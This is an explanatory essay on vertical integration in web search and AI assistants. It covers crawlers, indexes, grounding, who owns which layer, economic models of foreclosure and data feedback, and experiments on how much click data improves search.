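# Vertical integration of web search, stored web data and AI assistants

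## From web crawler to AI assistant: the layers and who owns them

Vertical integration means that one company owns successive stages of production, as when an oil company drills, refines and runs the petrol stations. In web search and AI, the stages are the crawler that copies web pages, the searchable database built from the copies, the platforms where people type and click, the language model, and the assistant. Assistants such as Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI answer questions or act for a user. Google owns all of these stages. Most of the other companies own some and get the rest from suppliers, who are sometimes also their competitors.

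Authorities in the United States and the European Union have ordered Google to share search data with competitors, so the subject is partly legal. What data or access lets an integrated company's assistant do things that rivals' assistants cannot? And what do regulators and outside researchers still need to check such an assistant?

### From a web page to an answer

When someone asks an AI assistant which flights airlines have cancelled today, the answer has to come from the web pages of airports and airlines, because no language model's training data includes it. Several layers of software have to work before that information reaches the user.

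The bottom layer is the crawler, a program that visits web pages and copies them. The web has no central register of pages, so Google's crawler, Googlebot, finds new addresses by following links from pages it already knows and by reading lists that site owners submit, according to Google's guide to how Search works. An algorithm decides which sites to visit, how often, and how many pages to take. Site owners can use a file named robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages not to fetch. Googlebot also runs a page's JavaScript in a recent version of Chrome, because many sites load their content by script and a crawler that skips the script may miss it. The robot that opens pages for ChatGPT runs no JavaScript, according to *Inside ChatGPT's retrieval stack*, a Search Engine Land article by Olivier de Segonzac, co-founder of the French search consultancy RESONEO. Airport departure boards often load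 their flights by script, and on such a page the robot would find the heading but no flights.

A company builds its index, the searchable database, from these copies. Google groups pages with similar content, picks one to represent the group, notes details such as its language and the country it concerns, and may then store it. Some pages are left out, but Google says its index holds hundreds of billions of web pages and other items. For flights, the size of the index matters less than how recently the crawler visited, because an entry from the morning may be wrong by noon. *Grounding at scale*, a Microsoft post about the Web IQ search service that the company launched in June 2026, treats the timing of return visits as a serious problem in its own right. It also reports that Web IQ needs only a few milliseconds to make new material searchable.

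When a question comes in, software picks entries from the index and puts them in order. Google describes hundreds of factors, among them the user's location, language and device, so a search for bicycle repair shops brings up different results in Paris and Hong Kong. An engine can also learn from search data, which records what people asked, which results they saw and in what order, and what they viewed and clicked. A company with few users has little of this data. If travellers looking for cancellations keep clicking the airport's own page and skipping a travel blog, those clicks are evidence that the airport's page should rank higher.

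It is unclear how much that handicap matters, but Microsoft's post suggests it may be shrinking. Web IQ converts questions and passages into vectors, which are lists of numbers that are closer together for texts with similar meanings, and then looks for the passages nearest to the question. Microsoft says one aim is to depend less on logs of popular queries and to surface pages whose click records understate their value. The company, which has a commercial interest in the product, gives no figure for its progress.

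The next layer is grounding, which means giving a language model retrieved documents at the moment it answers, so that the answer rests on them. Google Cloud's *Grounding with Google Search*, a guide for developers who build on Gemini, sets out the steps. The developer turns on a search tool. Gemini writes one or more search queries, sends them to Google Search, and composes a reply from what comes back. With the reply comes a record that ties stretches of the text to their sources, each with a confidence score. In Google's sample the query concerns weekend weather in Chicago. One source is the WeatherBug site and the other is a google.com address that holds Google's weather information for the city. The sentence with the temperatures rests on the google.com address alone, at a score of 0.87. So the material under the answer can include Google's own pages as well as other people's. (For its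 own products Google has an internal grounding system, which came to light in the US antitrust trial.)

ChatGPT goes through similar steps. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Search* describes how the product rewrites a question into targeted queries and may send more specific ones after the first results arrive. RESONEO's *What ChatGPT pulls, what it shows, what it cites* (2026) draws on 1,249 answers that the consultancy captured in July 2026. For each page, the model usually got a title, an address and roughly two hundred characters of text, and it opened the page itself in about one case in eighty. Where the result came from OpenAI's own index, the text dated from the last crawl. Such an excerpt is good enough for finding the capital of Peru but not much use for a list of cancellations.

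### Three routes from data to capability

Data can help an assistant in three ways, and arguments about Google's advantage go wrong when they run the three together.

The first is training, in which the developer feeds text to the model while building it. The model keeps general knowledge up to a cutoff date. This may include what a flight number looks like, or that snow closes runways. The second is retrieval, the route traced above, in which the assistant fetches documents when it answers, including those that list today's cancellations. The third is the user's own context: messages, calendar, location and past conversations. The assistant can identify which cancelled flight the user booked only from this context.

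The first two have separately named crawlers. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect pages it may train on and OAI-SearchBot to find pages for ChatGPT's search answers. A third robot, ChatGPT-User, fetches a page when someone's request calls for it. Anthropic divides the work the same way among ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User. The robots that act on a user's request still belong to retrieval, since they fetch web pages rather than information about the user's life. If a site admits both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, however, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes.

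The routes can also be combined. In an example from OpenAI's help page, a user asks for nearby restaurants they would like. ChatGPT has stored that the user is vegan and lives in San Francisco, so it searches the web for "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". The user data and the web data still come from different places, and a company can have plenty of one and none of the other.

Search data mostly serve retrieval, because they improve the ranking that determines which documents reach the model, though a company could also train a language model on them. An order that gives rivals Google's click records could therefore improve the pages their assistants find, but it would not give them any new information about the user's inbox.

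### What makes a capability privileged

A privileged capability is something an AI product does, or does better, because its owner has data or access that it does not offer to others on equal terms. Better research does not count, and neither does more computing power, which anyone with enough money can buy. Running JavaScript on a departures page does not count either, because it takes engineering and machines, and OpenAI could do it too.

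The issue is often whether the terms are equal. Google sells grounding, but Google Cloud caps it at one million queries a day unless the customer arranges for more, and charges for each search query that Gemini 3 models generate. The customer's application must also display Google's suggested searches unaltered, and tapping one must lead straight to a Google results page. Because the service grounds Gemini, a company with a competing model cannot use it to get Google's results for that model.

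Microsoft's case is less clear. It sells Web IQ to outsiders and describes it as the same infrastructure that powers Copilot and ChatGPT. This appears to make the retrieval layer unprivileged, although a launch post is not evidence about prices or contract terms. In the same post, Microsoft attributes the service's coverage to Bing's long history, which gave it infrastructure, spam signals, relations with publishers and feedback from operation. A newcomer could repeat some of this through investment, but the rest, especially the feedback, came from running a search engine with users and can't be bought from a supplier. I would count only the second part as privileged, but the line between the two is blurry and Microsoft has no reason to clarify it.

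The clearest test of whether data explains Gemini's advantage would be to give a rival the same data on the same terms and see whether the gap closes. Without that test, outsiders can't tell whether a good answer from Gemini comes from better data, a better model or more chips.

### Who owns which layer

Most of these companies train their own language models, so they differ mainly in the index below the model and the platforms around it.

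| Company | Crawler and web index | Search results from outside | Platforms where people type and click | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Googlebot; hundreds of billions of pages | None known | Search, Chrome, Android, YouTube, Gmail | Gemini |
| Microsoft | Bing's crawler and index, also sold as Web IQ | None known | Bing, Windows, Edge, Office | Copilot |
| Meta | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp | Meta AI |
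| Amazon | Own index; tens of billions of documents | Unconfirmed | Amazon's shop, Alexa devices | Alexa |
| Apple | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | iPhone, Mac, Safari | Siri |
| xAI | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | X | Grok |
| OpenAI | OAI-SearchBot; own index | Scraped Google results; Bing for some business accounts | ChatGPT itself | ChatGPT |
| Anthropic | Claude-SearchBot; extent of any index not public | Brave Search | Claude itself | Claude |
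| Perplexity | PerplexityBot; own index | Licensed third-party crawlers | Perplexity itself | Perplexity |

"Unconfirmed" marks a cell that no company document from 2026 supports. Meta, Apple and xAI clearly have the platforms, and with them much of the third kind of data, but it is unconfirmed which web index their assistants search. The Amazon entry also has weak support. It comes from Le Fil IA's *Ajoutez une recherche web sécurisée à Claude Desktop avec Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a machine-written French summary of an Amazon post about a search tool for developers. Alexa may not use the same index.

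The last three companies have no large platform besides their own assistant, so it matters a good deal whose index they use. Perplexity is the most independent of the three. The AI Engineer's *How Perplexity Built Their Search Engine* describes an in-house index fed by Perplexity's own crawler and by others it licenses. Perplexity puts the index at hundreds of billions of pages. Vespa, whose software Perplexity chose for its search, reports that Perplexity has since moved the web index to an internal system.

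Anthropic rents web search from outside firms. Its list of subprocessors, the firms that handle customer data on its behalf, had two entries under web search in the copy that ConductAtlas (2026) made on 21 July: Brave Search, an independent engine with its own index, and TurboPuffer, a search database. There is good evidence of Brave's role. In *Anthropic Trust Center*, Willison (2025) reports asking Claude for pelican facts when the feature launched and getting ten citations that exactly matched Brave's results. A later test of about 400 queries by the marketing firm Profound found a 79.2% overlap, according to Xponent21's *Anthropic Lists Two Web-Search Subprocessors Behind Claude* (2026). TurboPuffer's role is not publicly known. Xponent21, an agency that sells AI search optimisation, also points out that Brave's crawler skips any page that Googlebot is not allowed to crawl, so a site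 that blocks Google also disappears from Brave, and probably from much of what Claude can find.

OpenAI's help page says ChatGPT "sometimes partners with other search providers", and OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* names Bing as a possible recipient of queries from those accounts, with user details removed. Until July 2026, the data stream that ChatGPT sent to the browser included a field naming the pipeline behind each result. In that field, RESONEO found an in-house index labelled "labrador" and pipelines that delivered copies of Google's results bought from scraping firms. Peec AI, which sells tools for tracking visibility in AI answers, counts OpenAI's index plus at least eight outside providers. Its product chief picked a website with no search traffic and asked only ChatGPT about it on certain days. Google's statistics for the site jumped on those days.

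De Segonzac argues that Bing does not supply the in-house index, since only 1.5% of the index's addresses appear in Bing's top 20 for the same queries. This low overlap rules out a copy of Bing's results page. It is weaker evidence about Web IQ, which Microsoft says ChatGPT uses, because Web IQ selects passages by a different method.

OpenAI's own index falls short on questions like the flight one, whose answers change within the day. In July, RESONEO found that free accounts in the fast mode got about half their results for such questions from Google, but got all their results for questions with stable answers from OpenAI's index. Paid accounts in the slower "thinking" mode got 96% of their results for the fast-changing questions from Google. De Segonzac attributes the general pattern to cost, since OpenAI pays for scraped results and already owns the index. If so, OpenAI thought Google's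 results worth paying for on free accounts only when a question needed fresh information. The mix changes quickly. By mid-August, free users who pressed a new "Think" button got about three quarters of all their results from OpenAI's index.

Such measurements have since become harder. On 21 July the field naming the supplier disappeared from the stream on every account RESONEO monitors. The consultancy now infers the supplier from the length of the snippet and the shape of the title, and estimates that this method is about 98% accurate.

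## What economic theory says about owning several layers

In the 1950s and 1960s, many economists distrusted vertical integration because they feared that a company with a monopoly at one stage would use it to take over the next. The Chicago School, a group of economists and lawyers who trusted markets more than regulators, disputed that reasoning, and game theorists later showed that part of it holds under narrower conditions. Hart and Tirole (1990), in *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure*, noted that nearly everyone accepts that mergers between competitors can raise prices, but that people agree much less about mergers between a supplier and its customer. The Chicago School and its critics both have sound arguments, but for different kinds of market.

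### When integration is harmless or helpful

Suppose one company owns the only web index good enough to answer questions about today's events, and many companies with equally good assistants buy access to it. Serving each assistant subscriber costs the index owner $20 a month, and the assistant companies' only cost is access to the index. At a monthly price of P dollars, (100 − P) thousand people subscribe. A company that owned both layers would maximize its profit by charging $60, selling 40,000 subscriptions for a profit of $1.6 million a month.

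The single-monopoly-profit argument is that the index owner can earn the same amount without an assistant of its own. It charges the assistant companies $60 per subscriber, and competition among them keeps the price to users at $60. Buying an assistant company would add nothing to its profit, so it must have another reason if it does buy one, such as lower costs.

Riordan (2005), in *Competitive Effects of Vertical Integration*, lists three assumptions behind the argument: each unit of the final product uses a fixed amount of the input, barriers keep new suppliers out, and the monopolist can dictate terms. Large customers can negotiate, which weakens the last assumption. Riordan also describes a test on American railways, where one company often controlled part of a route and others competed on the rest. If the argument held, competition on the rest would not affect people shipping goods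 over the whole route. They fared significantly better where there was more competition, though regulation of railway rates might explain that.

Integration can even lower prices. If a single assistant company with no competitors replaces the many, the index owner earns the most by charging it $60 per subscriber, and the assistant company earns the most by charging users $80. Only 20,000 people subscribe. The index owner earns $800,000 and the assistant company $400,000. Together they earn $400,000 less than a single owner would, because each adds a mark-up and ignores the sales that the other loses. A merger removes the double mark-up, so the price falls to $60 and the number of subscribers doubles.

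A contract can achieve the same result as a merger. If the index owner supplies at its cost of $20 and collects a fixed monthly fee, the assistant company will choose $60 by itself. The argument for merging therefore applies only where companies can't write or enforce such a contract. When there are many possible customers, a fixed fee can also keep some of them out of the market. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a seller of AI with market power that typically charges both access fees, which have this effect, and usage fees, which raise its customers' cost per unit. If a regulator caps one fee, the seller relies more on the other.

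Joint ownership can also save money on design. Riordan argues that contracts have gaps, and that a single owner can adapt production when conditions change and has better reasons to invest. For instance, an owner of both index and model could lengthen the passages the index returns when a new model can use longer ones, without renegotiating with a supplier.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) weighs these gains against a loss of choice. In its model, a developer licenses a language model to a deployer, a company that adapts it into a product. The deployer learns from experience how to adapt that particular model, and in the second period a rival developer offers another one. Merging the developer and the deployer removes the licence fee. In the paper's illustrative numbers, the deployer then keeps 5 on each unit of use instead of 2.5, so it invests more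 in adaptation. But the merged company is committed to its own model, even if the rival's would be cheaper to adapt. Users and the merging companies gain when experience with one model helps a lot, but can both lose when it helps little. The damage is smaller if the merged company is allowed to use the rival's model for some of its work.

### When shutting out rivals pays

Foreclosure means that an integrated company denies rivals an input or customers they need, or worsens the terms of access. The single-monopoly-profit argument implies that foreclosure is pointless, because the owner of the search index already collects all the monopoly profit. Rey and Tirole (2006), in *A Primer on Foreclosure*, reply that the owner often can't collect all of it, because its customers don't trust it.

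Suppose the index owner sells to two identical assistant companies, Alpha and Beta. It would ideally supply each with enough for 20,000 subscribers, so that users pay $60, and charge each company $1.2 million. But if Alpha signs, the owner and Beta can do better by privately agreeing on 30,000 subscribers. The price to users then falls to $50, and the joint profit of the owner and Beta rises from $800,000 to $900,000. Alpha has paid $1.2 million for subscriptions that bring in $1 million. Expecting this, either company would refuse the original deal. If the deals stay private, each company ends up with about 26,700 subscribers at a price of about $47, and the index owner earns $1.42 million.

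The owner can recover the missing profit by buying Alpha and cutting off Beta. The price returns to $60.

| Who sells what | Price to users | Subscribers | Companies' total profit | Users' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company owns index and assistant | $60 | 40,000 | $1.6m | $0.8m |
| Index owner sells to many assistants at one public price | $60 | 40,000 | $1.6m | $0.8m |
| Index owner sells to a single assistant company | $80 | 20,000 | $1.2m | $0.2m |
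| Index owner sells to two assistants in private deals | $47 | 53,300 | $1.42m | $1.42m |

The users' gain is the difference between what subscribers would have been willing to pay and what they pay. The same merger lowers the price by $20 in one market and raises it by $13 in another. In *Vertical Mergers and Market Foreclosure*, Comanor and Rey (2004) treat this fuller use of existing market power as a separate route to harm, alongside collusion and raising rivals' costs.

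This kind of foreclosure is profitable when the input has no good substitute, the supplier can renegotiate in private, and the buyers compete hard with one another. If regulators require the index owner to offer every customer the same terms, it can promise not to undercut Alpha. The market then moves from the last row of the table to the second, and users pay more. Rey and Tirole leave out any benefits such a rule may have, so this result shows only one side effect of the rule.

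Most bottlenecks have some inferior substitute. Rey and Tirole find that an integrated owner may then prefer to sell its rivals a limited amount, because otherwise they would buy the substitute and the owner would lose the sale. Google's sale of grounding under a daily cap fits this pattern, but it also fits ordinary capacity limits. An integrated company's sales to rivals are therefore poor evidence that it isn't foreclosing them.

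An integrated supplier can also raise rivals' costs without refusing to supply them, by serving them more slowly, withholding features or charging more. It has a stronger bargaining position too. If a rival assistant turns down an offer and goes without search results for a month, some of its users move to the supplier's own assistant, so the supplier loses less from the delay than an independent one would.

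Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, states when such treatment pays. A company sells access to its language model and also runs an application that competes with its customers. Worse service to those customers sends some of their users to the company's own application, but it also drives some customers away and their fees with them. Degrading service pays if

α × m × S × (1 − S + s) > p × ρ × η / q

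On the left, α is the share of an application's quality that comes from the model, m is the company's profit margin on its own application, S is that application's market share and s is the share of each rival. On the right, p is the price of access, ρ is the probability that a rival buys it, η measures how strongly that probability responds to quality, and q is the quality that rivals get. This example uses the paper's values for Google (α = 0.8, m = 0.4) and its standard values for the other parameters (p = 0.15, ρ = η = 0.5), and assumes that q is 0.8 and each rival has 2% of the market. If Google's own application has a 30% share, the left side is 0.069 and the right side is 0.047, so degrading rivals' access is profitable. With a 10% share, the left side is 0.029, so it isn't profitable. A company that earns most of its revenue from access fees also has little reason to degrade access.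 Besanson uses this to explain why Anthropic, with about 80% of its revenue from businesses and developers, would gain almost nothing by degrading access for rivals of its consumer app.

The economic model has one supplier. The incentive shrinks when customers can switch between several suppliers, and software that routes requests among AI models makes switching easier. But if switching costs are high, the supplier may offer equal service at first and degrade it once customers depend on it.

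Besanson applies similar reasoning to an assistant that chooses which outside service handles a request. In this model, the owner favours its own services more when its profit margin is higher, when users are less attentive, and when outsiders find the choice harder to observe.

### Two models of the data feedback loop

Unlike foreclosure, a data feedback loop could shut out rivals without the owner taking any action against them. More users leave more data, which improves the product and attracts still more users. Economists disagree about how strong this effect is, mostly because they make different assumptions about diminishing returns to data.

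*Competing with Big Data* (Prüfer and Schottmüller, 2021) models two companies that take turns investing in quality, while users gradually move to the better product. An improvement of size x costs a company γx²/2 + αx(1 − D), where D is its share of users in the previous period, γ is the general difficulty of innovating and α is the importance of user data. If α = 0.4, the first small improvement costs 0.08 per unit for a company with 80% of users and 0.32 for one with 20%. The leader can therefore improve its product at a lower cost, which attracts more users and lowers its costs further.

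For almost any starting gap in quality between two companies, the market tips, meaning that one company eventually takes all the users. The range of starting gaps that let both survive shrinks exponentially as the time horizon lengthens. After tipping, innovation nearly stops. The loser gives up because it knows the leader can match any improvement at lower cost, and the leader then has no reason to spend on improvements. Hiring the leader's engineers doesn't help the loser, because the leader keeps the data.

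These results depend on quality having no upper limit. Prüfer and Schottmüller acknowledge that if there were one, the leader would eventually stop improving and the follower could catch up.

In *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, Hagiu and Wright (2020) model a product's value as its quality without any customer data plus an amount that grows with the number of past customers, up to a maximum. They later show that the results also hold when learning never stops. In their model, companies set prices and may sell below cost now to gain customers and learn from them.

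Suppose each period of serving the market adds 1 to a product's value, up to a maximum of 3. The incumbent has reached 3 and the entrant is at 0. Both firms value a dollar next period at 90 cents today. By Hagiu and Wright's formula, the entrant wins if its product, apart from what it has learned from data, is better by 0.1 × (3 + 2 × 0.9 + 0.9²), or about 0.56. This is much less than its data disadvantage of 3 because the entrant will soon have learned as much as the incumbent, so it can afford a period of losses. If the entrant learns faster or can keep learning for longer, it can win with a smaller product advantage, or none.

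The result changes when the price is fixed at zero. The entrant cannot offer a discount, so users compare the two products as they are now, and the entrant needs the full advantage of 3. Web search and the basic versions of most assistants are free, so data protect an incumbent in these markets better than they would if users paid.

Hagiu and Wright also distinguish learning across users, as when Google Maps predicts traffic from everyone's trips, from learning about one user, as when a thermostat adapts to a household. Learning about one user makes it harder for that person to leave. When a product does both, people want to choose the one they expect others to choose, because it will learn the most and they'll find it hard to switch later. Hagiu and Wright conclude that Google probably benefits from this in ordinary search, even though people can easily try Bing. In a later article, *Data-enabled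 learning*, they add that such effects are usually weaker than those of a telephone network, where each new subscriber directly makes the service more useful to the rest.

The two models also lead to different conclusions about forcing the leader to share its data. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, sharing gives both companies the same costs and removes the cause of market tipping. The effect on welfare is ambiguous because two companies now pay for research, but their numerical results suggest a gain where data matter a great deal. In Hagiu and Wright's model, an entrant that expects to receive the data has less reason to win customers with low prices beforehand. Consumers can end up worse off if the entrant's product was strong enough to make those prices attractive.

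### Why the advantage lies in rare queries

Neither paper specifies how steep a search engine's learning curve is, but the statistics of click rates can help. If the true click rate for a result is p and the engine has shown the result n times, the typical error of its estimated click rate (the standard error) is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. A rival with a tenth of the traffic that has shown the result a tenth as often would therefore have a standard error about 3.2 times as large.

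For a common query, the large engine has 100,000 views and the rival 10,000, so their errors in estimating a page's click rate are 0.14 and 0.46 percentage points. For a rare query with 100 views against 10, the errors are 4.6 and 14.5 points. The rival's error is about three times larger in both cases, but the errors are large enough to matter only for the rare query. If the best page for that query has a click rate of 30% and a worse one 15%, the large engine puts them in the wrong order about once in two hundred times and the rival about once in five. With the same click rates on the common query, neither would get the order wrong.

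Both models can therefore describe the same industry. Learning on any single query levels off quickly, as Hagiu and Wright assume. But people keep asking new things, and news, prices and flight cancellations make old clicks out of date. An engine that always has new queries to learn may never reach a ceiling, in which case Prüfer and Schottmüller's assumption is more accurate. The arithmetic also overstates the rival's handicap, because an engine can judge a page by its text and by clicks on similar queries.

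### What carries over to language models

A language model is trained mostly on general text, much of which competitors can also collect, so the assumption in Prüfer and Schottmüller's model that a company without users has no data does not hold. In Hagiu and Wright's terms, a new assistant starts with high quality before it has any users. OpenAI launched ChatGPT without a search engine's click history, and the product had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to Besanson.

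Exclusive possession is also harder to maintain for an AI model than for a search engine's click logs. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) models a competitor that enters the market by buying the incumbent's output at the going price and training its own model on it. Buying a search engine's answers doesn't expose its click logs in this way. But a distilled model holds at most what the incumbent's model contained, so it lacks newer information such as this morning's cancellations.

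An assistant still needs retrieval for rare and fresh questions, and the older economic models hold up better there. Search ranking for these questions improves with use, and the company that runs the search engine gets the click data. An assistant that remembers its user also fits Hagiu and Wright's account of learning about one person, since a user who switches has to start again. Xu and colleagues describe a third kind of learning, by companies that build products on a model. If these companies can reuse their experience with another model, the incumbent model provider finds it harder to keep them.

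Prüfer and Schottmüller's idea of connected markets applies most directly to Google. Two markets are connected if user data from one make it cheaper to improve the product in the other. If search is connected to another market, a company that dominates search will enter that market once its lead is large enough, unless entry costs too much, and can come to dominate it as well. Whether search and assistants are connected in this sense depends on how much search data improve an assistant's answers. Gemini's monthly users rose from 450 million to 750 million during 2025, by Besanson's figures. The theory would predict this growth, but a better model or a place on every Android phone could also explain it.

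### Conditions without sizes

The models can show under what conditions integration harms users, but estimating the size of the harm requires measured inputs. Besanson puts the gap between the quality Google gives itself and the quality it gives rivals at 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. Besanson describes the paper's numbers as illustrative, and several are based on judgement. As of April 2026, nobody had systematically measured the actual gap.

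The figure doesn't follow from the paper's formula either, which gives the gap as the left side of the condition above minus the right side, divided by a cost parameter set to 1. With the paper's values for Google and its twenty rivals, the left side can't exceed about 0.08 whatever the market shares are. The estimate that such conduct costs users and companies $66 billion a year, with a range of $35 billion to $95 billion, comes from the same exercise and deserves no more weight.

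The click-rate calculation is incomplete in a similar way. A tenfold difference in traffic always makes the rival's error about 3.2 times larger, but how much worse its answers are depends on how many queries are rare and how much a ranking can learn without clicks. Only experiments can measure those two quantities.

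## Experiments on how much data improves search and AI answers

Google's click logs are private, so researchers have studied the value of search data mostly through Bing, Yahoo and smaller engines. They follow new queries as clicks accumulate, take data away from an engine, or pay people to use a different one. Tests of AI answers are newer. They change the documents a model can search rather than the clicks used to rank results.

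### What an engine learns from clicks

Comparing common queries with rare ones is a misleading way to measure how much data improves search, because common queries are often easier. An engine hardly needs click records to find the website that someone typing "facebook" wants. *Scale Effects in Web Search* (2017), by He, Kannan and colleagues, avoided this problem by following the same queries as they became more popular. The data came from a web browser's logs of hundreds of billions of searches on two large, unnamed engines. The study used queries that had fewer than 200 clicks in the first three months and between 1,000 and 2,000 over the whole year, which gave about 8,000 queries for one engine and 10,000 for the other.

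Over a query's first 1,000 clicks, the click rate rose by about two percentage points, from roughly 67% on one engine and 71% on the other. Common queries had click rates roughly 20 points higher than rare ones, but most of that difference is probably because common queries are easier. New web pages can't explain the two-point gain, because about 98% of clicks went to pages the engines already knew, and that share stayed constant.

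It is hard to say whether two percentage points is a lot. In a hypothetical example from He and colleagues, a newcomer without any click data reaches a click rate of 60%, while the established engines reach about 70%. Two or three points would then be 20–30% of that gap.

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) made a similar estimate from Bing's logs in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*. For one year, they followed 43,991 search terms that Bing had no record of from the previous year. The click rate on the top result tends to fall as a query ages, perhaps because later searchers only want to check a date and don't need to click. The researchers therefore counted only the changes in clicks that occurred because Bing had put a different page on top.

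Their curve keeps rising but gets steadily flatter, with each doubling of the searches for a query adding roughly half a percentage point to the click rate. Going from 300 searches to 1,900 adds about 1.5 points on this curve, compared with about 2 in the earlier study of new queries. The similarity is reassuring, though both teams include current or former Microsoft employees.

Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, found little evidence that search engines became less accurate when they kept less data. They studied changes in storage policy that regulators had prompted, and measured accuracy by the traffic from the engines to other websites. According to a summary on the technology news site Slashdot, Bing cut its storage period from 18 months to 6, while Yahoo cut its period from 13 months to 3 and later raised it to 18.

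This result is compatible with the other two. Bing still had six months of everybody's searches. If that left a query with a third of its history, the loss on the curve from Bing's logs would be less than one point of click rate, which traffic figures might well miss. It is also unclear what the engines deleted. Occidental College, where Chiou teaches, mentions user data such as IP addresses, so the engines may have kept anonymous counts of clicks. The study is better evidence about old data than about a rival that never had the data at all. (Tucker had received Google funding for other research, though not for this paper.)

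### Rare queries and small engines

Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, directly varied the amount of click data used by Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. In April 2020 Cliqz sorted a week of German queries by popularity, and the researchers drew 1,000 from each of five popularity bands. Cliqz answered each sampled query with 12 different amounts of click data, from 100% down to 0.1%, without changing its algorithm or index. To imitate having 10% of the data, it divided each click count by ten and rounded down. A page with ten clicks therefore kept one at the 10% level and none at 1%.

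Human raters scored Cliqz's top five results for 493 of the queries on a seven-point scale. They also scored Google's and Bing's results for the same queries, without knowing which engine had produced which list. In the three more popular bands, Cliqz's results were about as good as Google's and stopped improving once it used about 20% of its data. In the two rarest bands, Cliqz's ratings were much lower and were still rising when it used all its data. Google's and Bing's ratings were only slightly lower on those queries.

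Click data therefore improves results for rare queries. The experiment can't show how much of the gap with Google that data would close, because Google also has a different index and algorithm, and Klein and colleagues leave the question open. Their method may understate the effect, since an engine with less data would also have noisier counts and train a worse algorithm. Cliqz went out of business soon after the experiment.

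The two rarest bands made up 74% of the searches in the Cliqz data, but that share applies to a small search engine and not to web search in general. Cliqz counted queries only among users of its own software, and a query that appeared once a week in that group could reach Google far more often. In Bing's logs, queries with fewer than 100 searches in a year made up 38.7% of all searches. He and colleagues judged that the two large engines would benefit significantly from more data on perhaps half of all queries, but only 15% of searches.

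An engine can also learn about a rare query from similar ones, but estimates of how much this helps differ. The first person to search for "Pasadena Ethiopian Restaurant" got excellent results from both large engines, because each part of the phrase was already familiar. He et al. grouped 1.1 billion rare queries by the pages people clicked and found about a tenth as many distinct intentions. They estimated that 1,000 searches for related queries raise the click rate by about two points, with an uncertainty range from almost nothing to 4.5. Allcott et al. found much less of this learning in Bing's data, because few queries have a close enough relative. They estimated that sharing Google's data would raise Bing's click rate by 1.5 points when allowing for related queries, compared with 1.3 otherwise.

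Knowing who is searching may make each search more informative. According to Klein and colleagues, a 2023 study of Yahoo data by Maximilian Schaefer and Geza Sapi found that the click rate rises as a query is searched more often, and rises faster when the engine can track individual users' browsing. The rate rose 3 to 5 points between a query's first search and its 5,000th. This would favour a company that owns a browser or holds user accounts, since it could learn more from the few searches a rare query gets. But the data are observational, so the users an engine can track may differ from the rest in other ways.

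A Chinese experiment, which Klein and colleagues also describe, comes closer to a test of data sharing between competitors. A smaller search engine had been using the market leader's data, through a software interface, to help suggest search queries to users. When researchers removed that access, clicks on the suggestions fell by 4.6%. A change in the search results themselves could have a larger or smaller effect.

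### Paying people to use Bing

Better results bring a rival search engine more users only if people notice them. In a 2020 study of online platforms by the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, market participants complained of a "catch 22". They argued that measures to help users choose another engine would not work until the other engines had enough search data to improve. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2024) cite this argument in *Pre-Analysis Plan*, and their experiment can be used to test it.

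In spring 2024 the researchers recruited 2,354 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. All used Chrome or Edge on a computer and installed a browser extension that recorded which search engines they used over the next two months. Before the experiment, 96% used Google for most of their searches. The researchers randomly divided these Google users into groups.

Researchers asked one group of people which search engine they wanted as their default and showed them how to set it. Only 1.2% switched to Bing, so the trouble of changing a setting does little to explain why people use Google.

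The researchers offered a much larger group $1, $10 or $25 to make Bing the default and do at least 90% of their searches there for 14 days. Bing's share of searches reached 31% among people offered $1, 64% at $10 and 74% at $25. Many people evidently have only a weak preference for Google, while some wouldn't give it up for two weeks even for $25. When the payments ended, the researchers asked everyone in this group to choose again, and 33% of those who had switched kept Bing. Unlike the people who had chosen without being paid, those who switched had used Bing for two weeks. Of those who kept Bing and answered a later survey, 66% said it was better than they had expected.

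A third group got $10 to use Bing for two days, with no reminder afterwards. Four in five accepted. Among those who complied, Bing still had 46% of searches two months later. In the exit survey, 38% of them said they had come to prefer Bing, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort.

The researchers also made Bing worse by having the extension reverse the order of results on each page, without telling users, for half of the people offered $10. These users gave Bing lower ratings, and the click rate on the top result fell by 15 percentage points. But Bing's share fell by only 3.4 points, with a standard error of 2.9, so the true effect could be zero or as large as nine points.

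Allcott and colleagues then combined these findings with the learning curve from Bing's logs to simulate what would happen if Google had to share its search data. Google's data would raise the click rate on Bing's top result from 23.5% to 24.8%. Reversing the search results changed the click rate about twelve times as much, yet barely changed Bing's share. The simulation covers only Google and Bing on US desktop computers, so their shares add up to 100%.

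| Simulated change | Google's share | Users' gain per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | $0 |
| Google shares its search data with Bing | 88.9% | $0.01 |
| Chrome asks users to choose an engine | 87.6% | $0.07 |
| Users know both engines, pay attention and can switch at no cost | 75.7% | $5.92 |
| The same, and Google shares its data | 75.6% | $5.94 |
| Bing is the default in every browser | 50.0% | −$72.91 |
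| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users choose | 74.2% | $0.06 |

Sharing the data leaves Bing's market share at about 11%, partly because people who have never tried Bing don't find out that it has improved. But even when users know both engines well, sharing adds only 0.1 percentage points. It adds half a point if users respond to quality as strongly as the researchers' data allow.

These results are close to the reverse of the "catch 22". Having people use Bing for two weeks and then choose freely lowers Google's share by about 15 points without any new data, while the data without that exposure doesn't lower it. This doesn't make setting Bing as the default a good policy, because it would cost users about $73 each per year. Many people who strongly prefer Google would never change the setting.

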